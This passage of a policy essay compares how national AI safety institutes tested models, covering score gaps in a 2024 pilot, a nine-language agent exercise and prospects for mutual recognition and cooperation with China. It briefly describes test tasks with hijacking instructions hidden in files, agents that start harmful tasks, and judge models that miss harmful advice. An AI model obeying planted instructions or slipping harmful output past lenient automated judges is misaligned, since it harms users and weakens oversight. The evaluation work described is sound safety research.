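The network's first exercise, a pilot in late 2024, is the best evidence of how much official laboratories can differ. American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) |
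|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was more than 6 points below the American one, although both institutes had used the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The institutes exchanged code and logs, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted the final number. After the fix, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2.

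The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. The ± figures match the standard error for the test's 1,319 problems, so the metrologists' formula gives U(d) = 2 × √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.6 points, which puts the two scores at the limit of agreement. Both institutes used the same problems, so the scores may differ because the British institute used different worked examples.

The gap on reading comprehension was 9.4 points, about nine times U(d). The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British gave it basic instructions and no examples. The stated uncertainties covered chance variation from the questions but not the choice of prompt, which mattered far more. Institutes could agree on one prompt in advance, but they would learn only how the model responds to that prompt. The pilot's other approach, reporting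 a range of scores across several prompts, is better because the published result then reflects the largest source of error.

### Agents in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the other, on hacking.

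The fraud and privacy part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, an innocent request came with a hijacking attack hidden in a file. Still others were risky by accident, such as a request to post a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The institutes divided the work like this:

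1. Staff translated the tasks, along with the simulated tools that the agents would use, and native speakers corrected the translations.
2. Singapore ran two models once on every task, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one.
3. Two other language models judged whether each agent had behaved safely.
4. People at the participating institutes judged the same records, with the models' verdicts kept on a separate sheet.

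The large model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the small one 23%. The large model's pass rate ranged from 33% to 57% depending on the language. With 156 tasks, a 46% pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance. One chapter gives the large model's English pass rate as 57% and another as 60%, so the reported figures are also uncertain.

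#### Scoring by language models

The better of the two judge models disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) had reported less disagreement in the second exercise, which tested two chatbots in ten languages. The highest rate was 18.9%, in Japanese. The chatbots often gave a warning and then the harmful advice, and the judge often missed the advice.

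These errors don't cancel out if most go in the same direction. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a judge passes 20 that people would fail and fails 5 that people would pass. Its pass rate will be 15 points higher than theirs. In the third exercise, both judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so a tester who relied on them could rank the languages wrongly. People are an imperfect reference too. The annotators had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it, and they sometimes reached different verdicts on the same record.

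#### Translation

If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent had to use, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety. The smaller model did 8 points better on private information in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the model was less capable in Farsi rather than safer, because agents often began a harmful task and then couldn't get the translated tools to work. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

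Countries differ in their laws as well as their languages. The second exercise included a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian evaluators pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so it would not be wrong for a model to help someone copy it there.

#### Agent setup

For the hacking part, British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-weight models ten times on each of 119 public puzzles. They then varied settings such as the randomness of the output, the token budget and the available tools. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. The stronger model solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in the easier set but only a tenth in the harder one. Doubling the token budget hardly improved the results.

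Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle were to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. One model also solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts but not others, so the single run in the fraud part seems too few.

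### What mutual recognition would still need

| Requirement | The network in late 2026 | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The same object to measure | Identical copies of open-weight models, but not of closed ones | Partly |
| An agreed reference value | No joint score with an uncertainty | No |
| Stated uncertainty | Covers luck and some settings, but rarely translation or judging | Partly |
| Peer review of laboratories | Members check one another's logs and labels, not whole laboratories | Barely |
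| A reason to accept foreign results | Possible savings, but no formal agreement | Barely |

The missing reference value would be the easiest to supply. Each institute would have to run the whole test itself. In the fraud part of the third exercise, only Singapore ran the main test, so that part compared people's verdicts, not laboratories' results. Three institutes ran the hacking puzzles, but Seah and colleagues analyze the results together instead of comparing scores between institutes. They also withhold the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

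Australia, Japan and South Korea rechecked Singapore's English labels, but stronger review might have caught other mistakes. For example, the hacking results show that more randomness hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F, while the closing recommendations state the reverse. The institutes wouldn't need to invent a review system, because accreditation bodies already inspect other kinds of testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, a documentary standard that covers staff, methods and records.

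It is harder to give governments a motive to recognise each other's test results. AI companies have less reason than exporters of physical goods to press for recognition, because few countries require a test before a company can sell a chatbot. Recognition could still save money, since Kenya could rely on a British result instead of building its own version of a £60 million institute, and developers could avoid repeating tests in different countries. Britain and Canada agreed in October to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of AI security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The agreement does not commit them to accept each other's test results.

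Supporters of recognition tend to overlook that if ten governments rely on one laboratory's flawed test, all ten make the same mistake. A sensible arrangement would have at least two laboratories test each important model independently before the other governments accepted the result.

### Other forms of coordination

The closest partnership is between the United States and Britain. Their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its full release in December 2024, as UK AISI records, and the partnership outlasted the White House order of June 2026. In July, the institutes published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 one week after its release. But UK AISI and CAISI published a single set of scores, so readers can't tell whether separate tests at the two laboratories would have agreed. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated network, which is consistent with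 a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Ten more attempts at a second laboratory would have narrowed that range and helped show whether the two laboratories get similar results.

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and explains where experts disagree. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024, and about 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers for the first full edition in January 2025. The report can point out that two institutes' findings conflict, but it cannot resolve the conflict with a new test, and it depends on what companies and governments publish.

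The United States and China also both belong to international standards committees. The main one for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, writes documentary standards. A common procedure would have prevented some of the pilot's differences, but a committee can't make laboratories follow the procedure or prove that it measures the right thing.

The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

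- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third would create the most work for measurement institutes. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The British budget also put £500 million toward a package that includes AI testing, cyber defense and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't specify how much is for testing.

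The G20 has an advantage over the network because it includes China, but it does not include Singapore, which ran much of the network's largest exercise. Britain would also be asking other countries to adopt standards before it has a dedicated AI law of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the international agreement first.

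### With China or without it

Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

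The best reason to restrict testing to allies is that people can learn how to do dangerous things from the tests. A good hacking test contains realistic attacks, and a method for drawing out a model's best work can also help a rival improve its own models. American companies might refuse to hand over unreleased models if Chinese officials would see the results. Allies already have secure ways to exchange such information. Britain and Canada, for example, plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels. A Chinese state laboratory might publish only the results that suited its government, though American institutes face similar pressure.

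There are also arguments for including China in the network. Leaving it out would not keep its models out of other countries, since anyone can download the open-weight ones. Warnings about Chinese models and American companies' safety claims would be more credible if a Chinese laboratory confirmed them. Chinese testers could also find mistakes in Mandarin tests that foreigners miss. If China is excluded, its market regulator will build its own system of AI metrology, and each side will have more reason to dismiss the other's results. There is a precedent for cooperation in seismology, where scientists from rival blocs exchanged data because their governments didn't trust each other.

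The United States and China began a dialogue on AI around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Two months later, however, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report.

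Much of the disagreement disappears once the tests are specified. Nearly all the tasks in the network's three exercises came from public benchmarks, so a Chinese laboratory could have taken part without learning any secret questions. The security objection is convincing for tests of unreleased models or weapons knowledge, but not for an exercise that checks whether two laboratories mark the same answers the same way.

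### Tests that reveal little

In a paper published with the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argues for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and methods of a test but withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Under that rule, a wide group of countries could share tests of how agents handle private data, how well models work in different languages, and how reliable judge models are. They could start by sending every laboratory the same 500 harmless agent records and comparing the marks each one gives, which would not require access to any company's model.

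For dangerous skills, laboratories could share a harmless version of the secret test. The harmless version of a hacking test might use old, patched software flaws, and that of a biology test might use a safe laboratory procedure. A laboratory whose scores on the harmless version agreed with the others' would have shown that it can run this kind of test, and foreign governments could give more weight to its summary of the secret one. Metrology institutes similarly use one key comparison to support claims about a wider range of measurements. Allied experts would still need to review the secret questions, because agreement on the harmless version wouldn't show that those questions were good.

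The United States and China could begin with two open-weight models, one from each country, and a set of harmless tasks. Each government's laboratory would test both models, and the two laboratories would publish their scores and uncertainties at the same time. If the scores disagreed, the laboratories could exchange logs and look for the cause, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in 2024.
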